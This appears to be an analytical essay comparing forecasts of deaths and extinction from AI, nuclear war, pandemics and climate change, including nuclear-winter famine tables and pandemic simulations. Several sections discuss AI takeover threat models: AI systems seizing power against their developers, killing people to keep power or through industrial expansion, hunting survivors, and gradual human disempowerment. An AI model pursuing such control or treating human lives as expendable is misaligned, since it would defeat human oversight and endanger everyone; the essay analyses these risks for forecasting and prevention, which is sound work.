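In mathematics, AI has already progressed faster than the slow scenario. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checks 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own as a LEAP panellist, against what happened. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

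Progress in software is easier to compare with the scenarios, because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts expected 8-hour tasks in 2030, and superforecasters expected them in 2028.

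Those dates look late. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports a UN scientific panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months. If METR's measure grew at that rate from May 2026, it would reach 8 hours between October 2026 and February 2027, and 40 hours, the working week in the moderate scenario, between summer 2027 and summer 2028. The scenarios require a higher success rate than the measure's 80%, so their full conditions would take longer to meet.

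The rapid scenario requires much more, especially from robots. In a comment on an article about LEAP, one reader noted that Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, and argued that even the slow scenario was too optimistic. Todd found no large effects on output or employment so far, but this is weak evidence against the rapid scenario because the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) treats stalling, slowing, continued and accelerating progress as all plausible until the end of the decade.

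AI already matches or exceeds much of the slow scenario in mathematics and software, and it would keep those abilities if progress stalled now. The moderate scenario best fits present evidence, but rapid progress is a serious possibility for work done on a computer and a more distant one for manual work.

LEAP does not provide a clear probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. But the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would pick "rapid" in 2030. Someone who gave rapid progress a 23% chance but expected some panellists to misjudge it might correctly answer 35%. Others may have ignored the wording and given a probability. The institute corrected its report but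 defended asking about the panel's future verdict, because nobody could otherwise score the answers.

Answers to a later LEAP question suggest that experts' real probability was lower. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive this century and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. LEAP defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Together these forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That is nine years after the deadline for the rapid scenario, which also requires good robots. The definitions differ, and AGI has to master every such occupation, but an expert with those views would hardly expect the rapid scenario by 2030.

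The experts' 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, in the middle row of the table, reflects how fast they expected AI to advance as of early June 2026, before the September results in mathematics. Someone who now thinks rapid progress is more likely than they did, but accepts their other judgements, would put the figure between 5% and 10%.

### How far the 2022 forecasters misjudged AI

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts and finds that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance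 at the Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

Experts made larger mistakes on other topics. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

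The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, including extinction, so these results don't show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The catastrophe questions will be hard to score even in 2030. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by then and experts gave 0.35%, so if no such catastrophe happens, the outcome will be consistent with both forecasts.

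The errors about AI are relevant to when very capable AI will arrive, which is one input to the century-long figures, but not to how dangerous it would be. A forecaster could be badly wrong about AI's exam scores in 2025 and still be right that advanced AI is unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

Hadshar reports a survey after the tournament that asked 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts how likely extinction would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as deep. With that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians given AGI were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The 0.225% is lower than the tournament's 0.38% because only some superforecasters answered the later survey. Its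 question also defined extinction less exactly.

If a forecaster with consistent views put the risk of extinction at 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, their chance of AGI by 2070 could be at most 22.5%. Superforecasters on LEAP now expect AGI much sooner. In spring 2026, their median forecasts were an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, an even chance that it comes by 2047, which together imply a 40% chance by 2047. LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. Still, if the chance of AGI by 2070 were 60% and the superforecasters of 2022 kept their other views, their estimate of extinction risk would be about 0.6%, more than two and a half times their original 0.225%.

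Superforecasters already ranked AI first for extinction, so a higher estimate would only widen its lead. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a higher estimate could reverse the order. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons 4% and AI 2.13%, so AI would move ahead if its figure slightly less than doubled. Nobody asked them for that figure on the assumption of AGI, but if it rose in the same proportion as their extinction figure, it would reach about 5.7%. Nuclear weapons' first place among superforecasters therefore depends largely on a view of how fast AI would advance that they have since revised.

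### War, disease or AI?

AI's share also depends on which deaths forecasters attribute to AI. LEAP asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and its members interpreted the phrase differently. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Members who gave it a small share treated war, disease and the other main hazards as substantial dangers in their own right.

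A modest amount of reclassification would change the ranking. In the rapid world, AI is at 10% and nuclear weapons are at about 3.3%. If a third of AI's 10% came from nuclear wars that AI had helped to start, counting those wars under nuclear weapons instead would put both at about 6.7%. In the slow world, AI would draw level with nuclear weapons if just under a fifth of the nuclear risk came from wars in which AI played a decisive part, and forecasters counted those wars under AI.

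In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* (2024), Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance of various disasters killing at least a million people within ten years. One member gave superintelligent AI a 40% chance of arriving in that time. Counting wars fought with AI, the same forecaster put the chance of AI causing a million deaths at 70% if superintelligent AI arrived and 20% if it didn't, which gives 40% overall. That is well above the 22% the group gave for a natural pandemic of that size. In the 2008 survey, a natural pandemic was judged six times as likely as AI to kill a million people. But the overall 40% is one person's estimate and overlaps with the group's estimate for war, and other comments show that forecasters were unsure whether to count wars caused by AI as AI disasters at all.

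Disease raises the same difficulty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

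Someone who classifies deaths by what people die of would count the whole 1.5% as disease. Counting the difference AI made would instead attribute 1.2 of the 1.5 points, or four-fifths of the risk, to AI and the rest to disease. Under LEAP's wording, AI might account for none of it, because a person would have released the pathogen. An epidemic of 100,000 deaths is far too small to count as a catastrophe on LEAP's scale, but the same choice about how to attribute deaths arises at any size.

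The study's experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% in a scenario where AI gave many non-experts dangerous laboratory skills. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A government that budgeted by hazard would probably pay for the first safeguard under AI and the second under disease, although both would help prevent the same epidemic.

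## How many people would each kind of catastrophe kill?

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill most people now alive, mainly through famine, and still leave more than a billion survivors. A pandemic would probably leave survivors too, and climate change would kill over decades. The toll of an AI takeover is much harder to guess, because a takeover could kill everyone or almost no one. AI's rank therefore depends on both how likely a takeover is and what would happen to people afterward.

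### Three stages on the way to extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. At the origin, something starts to do damage. In the scaling stage, the damage grows into a global catastrophe. In the endgame, it reaches everyone or stops the survivors from ever recovering. Humanity has a defence at each stage: prevention, response and resilience. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is a product:

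*P*(extinction) = *P*(a catastrophe starts) × *P*(it becomes global, if it starts) × *P*(it kills everyone, if it becomes global).

The last factor is the extinction share. A hazard that is very likely to get through the first two stages can still rank low for extinction because it nearly always leaves someone alive.

### Nuclear war

If enough soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, the hunger after a nuclear war would kill far more people than the explosions. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground.

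In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated the famine that would follow wars of different sizes. They put various amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting temperature, sunlight and rainfall to simulate four staple crops and the world's fisheries. From the harvests they calculated the calories each country would have in the second year, after its stored food had run out. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, give people half of the grain that livestock now eat, and feed as many people as they could at 1,911 calories a day, leaving the rest with nothing.

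| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

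The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, in which China is also hit.

The explosions alone don't kill a tenth of humanity in any of these wars. The largest war kills 360 million people outright, while a tenth of the 2010 population the modellers used, 6.7 billion, is 670 million. With famine included, every war except the smallest kills more than a tenth. A forecaster who doubts the famine should also doubt that most nuclear wars would count as global catastrophes in the XPT or LEAP, unless the breakdown of society killed about as many people. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause water and power systems to collapse far from any blast.

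Even the largest war would leave about 1.4 billion people with food at the end of the second year, roughly 270,000 times the XPT's threshold for extinction. More would die later, because crop production would still be about 90% below normal three to four years after the war, and the cooling would last for about a decade. Most countries would lose more than three-quarters of their people by the end of the second year. Australia would do much better because it relies on wheat, and spring wheat there grew as well as usual or better in the simulation. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, although both would probably receive many refugees. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of where people could best withstand different disasters, finds Australia resilient in the widest range of scenarios, but finds no place that is safe from all of them.

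Political decisions about how to use and share food could change the death toll by billions. In the war with 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people go without food if trade stops. The same harvest could feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and divided the food equally across the world, though that much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war.

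The modellers also left out some adaptations, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on these foods and calls for field trials in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. Other omissions make the estimates too optimistic. The crop simulations don't include shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination or the extra ultraviolet light that would come through a damaged ozone layer.

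### The dispute over soot

The largest uncertainty is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, found gaps at nearly every step from the explosions to the famine, and these uncertainties add up. Researchers know little about how much material in a modern city would burn, whether separate fires would merge into firestorms, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would remove.

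The review also found that some earlier studies assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. Its own scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, which would produce about 68 million tonnes of soot at the famine study's ratio of soot to weapons. That amount falls between the last two rows of the table, which implies that famine would kill between 2.5 and 5.3 billion people. The toll would be lower if many warheads hit missile silos instead of cities, because a silo in open country has much less around it to burn.

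Scientists on both sides of the nuclear-winter dispute largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that they split by employer over whether the soot would get there. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear force has influenced their judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some XPT forecasters suspected bias on the other side, because many nuclear-winter researchers had campaigned for arms control.

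CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Brian Toon, one of the famine modellers, suggests that nuclear explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social breakdown could kill about ten times as many, approaching the population of the planet. Better measurements would help, but few exist. The announcement says that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings and that no US federal agency has set up a research programme. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

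The dispute over nuclear winter affects forecasts of extinction much more than those of a global catastrophe. Nuclear experts in the XPT gave nuclear weapons twice the superforecasters' probability of killing a tenth of humanity, but about seven times their probability of causing extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about the winter that would follow a nuclear war than about the chance of the war itself. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

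### Pandemics

A severe outbreak of an infectious disease slows its own spread, because fewer people remain susceptible and people cut their contacts. Suppose each case would infect *R* others if everyone were susceptible and met as usual. If only a share *s* of people are still susceptible, and people cut their contacts to a fraction *c* of normal, each case infects about *R* × *s* × *c* others. With *R* = 3, the outbreak stops growing once a third of people are immune and everyone has halved their contacts, because 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. People also tend to avoid one another more when a disease is deadlier.

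Isolation protects some people from the start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that some groups go for months without outside contact, and others have enough stored food for several years. A disease would have to reach all of them to cause extinction. One that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, which is 160 times the XPT's threshold.

An engineered pathogen might get past some of these defences. RAND, a US research organisation, considers three types in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense*: one that spreads very fast, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists in the environment and also threatens animals and plants. With the second, people would not get the warning that makes them change their behaviour. Avoiding other people would not be enough to protect against the third. RAND proposes protections such as respirators,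 air cleaning and sealed safe zones, which work even if nobody has identified the pathogen.

A pandemic could therefore kill anywhere from thousands of people to billions, with a small and very uncertain chance of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review, concludes that the likelihood and scale of pandemics and nuclear war strongly justify preventing them, but that it is unclear whether either could plausibly wipe out humanity.

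### Climate change

Warming causes harm over decades, so people have time to move, plant different crops and build defences. The National Academies contrast this with the sudden cooling after a nuclear war, which would leave little time to adapt. A slow disaster is also less likely to overwhelm every country at once.

Climate change is slow, which helps people adapt but also makes prevention harder. People burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate. Even now, each country gains from its own emissions while sharing the damage with everyone else. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for a worse case in which the climate is more sensitive than expected and continued emissions trigger a catastrophic shift. Warming could also contribute to other disasters by weakening the institutions that would have to respond to them.

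The table compares the hazards by stage. Its last row applies the same scheme to an AI takeover.

| Hazard | How it could start | How it could become global | Why some people would probably survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Accident or deliberate attack | Explosions, then famine | Some regions are far from the targets and can still grow food |
| Pandemic | Nature, accident or malice | Spread from person to person | Isolation, immunity and changed behaviour |
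| Climate change | Ordinary activity by billions of people | Warming over decades | Time to move and adapt |
| AI takeover | Developers build a system with goals they did not intend | AI systems gain lasting control | The AI has a reason to spare them, or cannot reach them |

### Could AI pursue the survivors?

People who survive the first three hazards mostly need to outlast them. Soot eventually settles, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. AI systems in control of the world might stay in control, and they could search for survivors. Freitas-Groff mentions in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that asteroids and similar threats may be a poor guide to AI for this reason, since something that acts on purpose is likely to do more damage than an accident.

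Sceptics in the XPT replied that an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in the Sahara or uncontacted tribes. This is a good reply if the AI kills only to protect its power, because a few thousand people without modern weapons would hardly threaten it. The reply is much weaker if the AI has another reason to kill people, or kills them as a side effect.

In 2025, a team at RAND asked whether an AI could cause human extinction through existing hazards, and considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Michael Vermeer, a member of the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would disprove this. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the team judged extinction by AI possible but extremely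 difficult. It considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes, and pandemics a bigger threat.

These results fit the evidence on each individual hazard. A nuclear war started by an AI would leave survivors in the southern hemisphere, just as one started by anyone else would. The main weakness of the approach is that it tests AI against known hazards, and a system much more capable than people might find another method. "Conclusively" is also a high standard. A scenario can fail to meet it and still have a 1% chance of happening, enough to put AI first in many rankings by extinction risk.

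The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* criticised the RAND team for reaching a sceptical conclusion when many leading AI researchers had warned of extinction, and for advising against a pause in AI development. The researchers' warnings are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they don't show a mistake in the analysis. Whether to pause is a separate question, because the risk of a takeover that leaves people alive could also justify a pause.

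### How deadly would a takeover be?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, about half of the people then alive would die, on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, but they usefully give separate figures for each way people might die.

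| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AI systems | 25% | 15% |
| Killing to gain or keep power | no figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |

The figures for killing to gain or keep power assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Together, the three causes give the 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. The average share killed is therefore 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%.

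Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk. AI systems with no interest in people might cover the Earth with factories, boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources the AI systems could eventually gain in space by well under a billionth. Even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough for them to spare people.

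He gives an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive of this kind. They might have picked up some concern for people in training, or expect a reward from someone else who cares, such as an alien civilisation they meet later. Even if they did have a slight motive, there is about a 20% chance that it would not be enough, because the systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, might be racing against one another, or might never get round to such a minor goal. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that such a motive exists and saves most people from the expansion. It would do little to prevent killing during the takeover, when sparing people could make the AI systems lose.

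The result depends heavily on that 85%. A commenter on the notes agreed with much of the reasoning but put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10–15%. They argued that developers who had made an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover too. With that figure, the chance that a slight motive saves people from the expansion falls from about 70% to about 10%, and extinction becomes the usual result of a takeover. There is little evidence for choosing between the two guesses, because both concern the leftover preferences of systems that nobody has built.

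Greenblatt's definitions also make his death toll higher than it would be in a forecasting tournament. He counts a person as dead if the AI drastically alters their mind without consent, and he counts extinction that occurs up to 300 years after the takeover. The XPT's forecasts stopped at 2100.

Another critic argues that a takeover would kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and puts the average share killed at about 89%. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so either they would have to stop the AI early or it would have to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can hold off a disaster for a while, but deaths could rise suddenly once they fail. The critic compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. The critic also doubts that a rogue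 AI would calmly weigh what it would give up by keeping people alive, because current systems often misbehave erratically.

The argument about resistance is persuasive for a slow or contested takeover, but weaker for the case Greenblatt describes, in which the AI systems already have effectively all the power and little to fear from people. The comparison with airliners seems doubtful, because everyone on an airliner goes through the same crash, while people on Earth are scattered and would face very different conditions. These differences are why the nuclear famine estimates give death tolls between a few per cent and 80% of humanity.

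The 89% also leaves out most takeovers that kill almost nobody. The critic gives a 29% chance that nearly everyone dies (including cases where a few people survive in something like a zoo), an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the average share killed across the first two groups is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. So "takeover" here appears to mean the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die. If another 10 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to about 70%.

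For a world of 8 billion people, Greenblatt's estimate comes to about 4 billion deaths per takeover and the critic's to about 7.1 billion. Greenblatt's figure is lower than the toll of the largest nuclear war in the famine study. A takeover is still the greater extinction risk because Greenblatt gives it a 25% chance of killing everyone, while the nuclear war would kill most people but leave more than a billion alive.

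The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two on average deaths, but by about a factor of three on extinction. Both gaps are smaller than the disagreement over how likely an AI catastrophe is. In the XPT, AI experts gave a probability almost six times as high as superforecasters did for an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

### Takeover without mass death

AI systems could control most of the world's resources while most people stayed alive. Freitas-Groff estimates the two outcomes separately using reference classes, groups of past events that resemble the arrival of AI more capable than humans. One is the arrival of a more intelligent species. Large animals often went extinct soon after humans reached their territory, but many other species survived with less land. Another is the power of governments and companies, which control a large share of resources without killing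 off the people who belong to them.

Depending on how they are averaged, these comparisons imply that AI would control about 16% to 26% of present human resources by 2070, and that the chance of AI-caused extinction is about 0.03% to 4%. Even the lowest average for control is four times the highest for extinction. The first range is mostly an expected share of resources and the second is a probability, so they are not strictly the same kind of quantity. Freitas-Groff notes that AI control could in principle leave humanity better off. The chance of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two ranges.

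Humans could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who argue that the danger may come from several social systems that each drift away from human influence. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to serve people. If AI does the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken. A company that replaces its staff with AI and a government that comes to depend on AI companies for revenue may each be making a sensible decision, yet people could end up unable to regain control. By then they might be poor and neglected or living comfortably.

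A permanent loss that killed nobody would count fully on a list of existential risks but not on a list of deaths or in LEAP's catastrophe forecasts. So a forecaster could without contradiction give a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe as LEAP defines it.

Disempowerment may explain part of AI's lead on lists of existential risks. Ord's 2020 estimate for unaligned AI was 1 in 10. If all of that risk came from takeovers, and a takeover had Greenblatt's 25% chance of causing extinction, the chance of extinction from AI would be 1 in 40, slightly below Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. AI's lead over engineered pandemics on Ord's list therefore might not hold on a list of extinction risks alone. Pandemics wouldn't necessarily rank first on that list, though, since some of Ord's pandemic risk presumably comes from a permanent collapse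 with survivors.

### The question that AI researchers answered

The best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction and disempowerment in a single probability. In 2023 it asked some of its 2,778 respondents for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each of them saw one of three versions of the question.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
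|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are sensitive to wording. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the version about losing control should have produced a probability no higher than the broader one, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, which may explain some of the gap, but naming a specific cause probably also made the outcome easier to imagine.

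A median of 5% could therefore describe very different futures. The table shows what it would mean if the whole 5% came from AI takeovers in a world of 8 billion people.

| What a takeover would do | Existential catastrophe | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 5% | 5% | 400 million |
| Kill 89% of people on average, as the critic estimates | 5% | about 3.9% | about 360 million |
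| Kill half of people on average, as Greenblatt estimates | 5% | about 1.3% | about 200 million |
| Kill nobody | 5% | 0% | 0 |

The critic's extinction figure includes the cases in which a few people survive in captivity. All four rows fit the same survey answer, so the survey can support ranking AI high on a list of existential hazards but cannot establish its rank by extinction or by deaths.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) later put an adapted version of the combined question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, so they probably worried about it more than most people. Their answers also don't show whether they expected people to die or to lose control.

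Lists of P(doom) estimates share this ambiguity. Forecasters could remove it by estimating separately how likely AI is to kill everyone and how likely it is to take permanent control while most people survive.

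## Which hazard causes the most expected deaths?

On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear weapons cause more expected deaths than AI unless a typical nuclear catastrophe kills barely more than a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. AI leads by a wide margin on the specialists' figures. Most pandemics kill too few people to reach that threshold, but if the superforecasters are right, these smaller pandemics together may kill more people than AI or nuclear war.

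### The formula

Some outcomes kill everyone, and others kill many people but leave survivors. A hazard's expected deaths are the sum of the two:

*E* = *N* × [*P*(extinction) + (*P*(catastrophe) − *P*(extinction)) × *f*]

*N* is the world's population, taken as 8 billion. *P*(extinction) is the chance that the hazard kills everyone by 2100. *P*(catastrophe) is the chance that it kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction also counts as a catastrophe, so subtracting *P*(extinction) from *P*(catastrophe) leaves the chance of a catastrophe with survivors. The last term, *f*, is the average share of people that those catastrophes kill, which is more than 0.1 by definition.

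The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction and a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe, which leaves 1.75% for catastrophes with survivors. If those kill a tenth of humanity on average, AI's expected deaths are 8 billion × (0.38% + 1.75% × 0.1), or about 44 million, of which 30 million come from extinction. For nuclear weapons, the chances are 0.074% for extinction and 3.926% for catastrophes with survivors, so the same calculation gives about 37 million expected deaths, of which only 6 million come from extinction.

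The table repeats the calculation for higher values of *f* and for the specialists in each hazard. These totals come from putting the group medians into the formula, and no forecaster gave them directly.

| Expected deaths by 2100 (millions) | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.3 | *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 44 | 72 | 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 37 | 100 | 163 |
| All pathogens, superforecasters | 15 | 44 | 72 |
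| AI, specialists | 312 | 456 | 600 |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 104 | 223 | 342 |
| All pathogens, specialists | 104 | 149 | 194 |

Among superforecasters, AI leads at the lowest possible value of *f* and nuclear weapons lead at the other two. The break-even value comes from setting the two sums equal:

0.38 + 1.75*f* = 0.074 + 3.926*f*, so *f* = 0.306 ÷ 2.176 ≈ 0.14.

AI therefore ranks above nuclear weapons only if the average catastrophe with survivors kills between 10% and 14% of humanity. By specialists' estimates, AI ranks higher whatever the value of *f*, as long as it is the same for both hazards, because AI has the higher probability both of extinction and of a catastrophe with survivors.

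The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others, so each comparison uses the same kind of forecaster for both hazards.

### A different toll for each hazard

There is no reason to expect AI and nuclear weapons to have the same *f*. The table shows what share of humanity a nuclear catastrophe with survivors would have to kill, on average, for nuclear weapons to match AI in expected deaths.

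| Share killed by an AI catastrophe with survivors | Nuclear share needed, superforecasters | Nuclear share needed, specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 30% | 21% | 69% |
| 50% | 30% | 93% |
| 80% | 43% | impossible |

Greenblatt guessed that AI takeovers that stop short of extinction would kill 35% of people on average. That average includes takeovers that kill almost nobody, which would not count as catastrophes, so the formula should use a higher value. With 50%, the superforecasters' figures give about 100 million expected deaths from AI. Expected deaths from nuclear weapons would be the same if nuclear catastrophes killed 30% of humanity.

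In the 2022 famine study, the simulated wars that passed the 10% threshold left between 14% and 79% of people without food. The war between India and Pakistan with 37 million tonnes of soot left 31% without food, which is close to the break-even point. The war between Russia and the United States left 79% without food, which would put nuclear weapons far ahead, with about 250 million expected deaths on the superforecasters' figures.

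Doubts about nuclear winter lower this value less than one might expect. Without a severe famine, most nuclear wars would kill too few people to count toward *P*(catastrophe), and *f* would describe only the wars that still did. The superforecasters' 4% presumably already reflects the chance that nuclear winter is mild, so reducing *f* for the same reason would partly count that doubt twice.

By the specialists' estimates, the average nuclear catastrophe would have to kill 45% of humanity for nuclear weapons to match AI in expected deaths, even if AI catastrophes with survivors killed only a tenth. That toll is possible if most nuclear catastrophes are wars between Russia and the United States. But if AI catastrophes with survivors killed half of humanity, the nuclear toll would have to be 93%, higher than in any war the famine study simulated.

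### What the formula leaves out

These totals leave out any disaster below the threshold, even one that kills 700 million people. They therefore exclude the smallest war in the famine study, which left 255 million people without food. Counting such a war would add about 2.5 million expected deaths for each percentage point of its probability. The totals also leave out non-nuclear wars and slow harms.

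Small AI disasters, however likely, would not move AI up this ranking. The MIT survey counted a million deaths as catastrophic, but a 10% chance of a million deaths adds only 100,000 expected deaths to AI's total. Adding 100 million would take something like an even chance of a disaster that killed 200 million people.

For pandemics and climate change, the omission is much more serious, because most of their expected deaths come from events that the formula excludes.

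### Pandemics below the threshold

The most detailed estimate comes from Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They simulated how diseases spread between places, using data on travel, vulnerability and each country's preparedness. Each run drew values for unknown quantities from probability distributions and followed an outbreak until transmission stopped. Together the runs made up 100,000 simulated versions of the next year. In these simulations, influenza and new coronaviruses killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola killed an average of 26,000.

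Most simulated years had few or no deaths, but a small number had enormous tolls. Each year had a 4.2% chance of starting an outbreak that killed at least 10 million people, and a 0.6% chance of starting one that killed at least 100 million. Outbreaks that killed more than 50 million people accounted for 68% of all deaths. The toll exceeded 220 million, less than 3% of humanity, only once in a thousand simulated years on average.

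An average of 2.5 million deaths a year comes to 185 million over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, more than any of the superforecasters' totals in the first table. This total assumes a constant yearly risk, but Madhav and colleagues think the risk is more likely to rise, because people and wild animals are coming into closer contact and international travel is growing. They also call the 2.5 million a lower bound. Their model excludes bacteria, diseases carried by insects and viruses still unknown to science, and it stops counting deaths once a new disease settles into a regular seasonal pattern.

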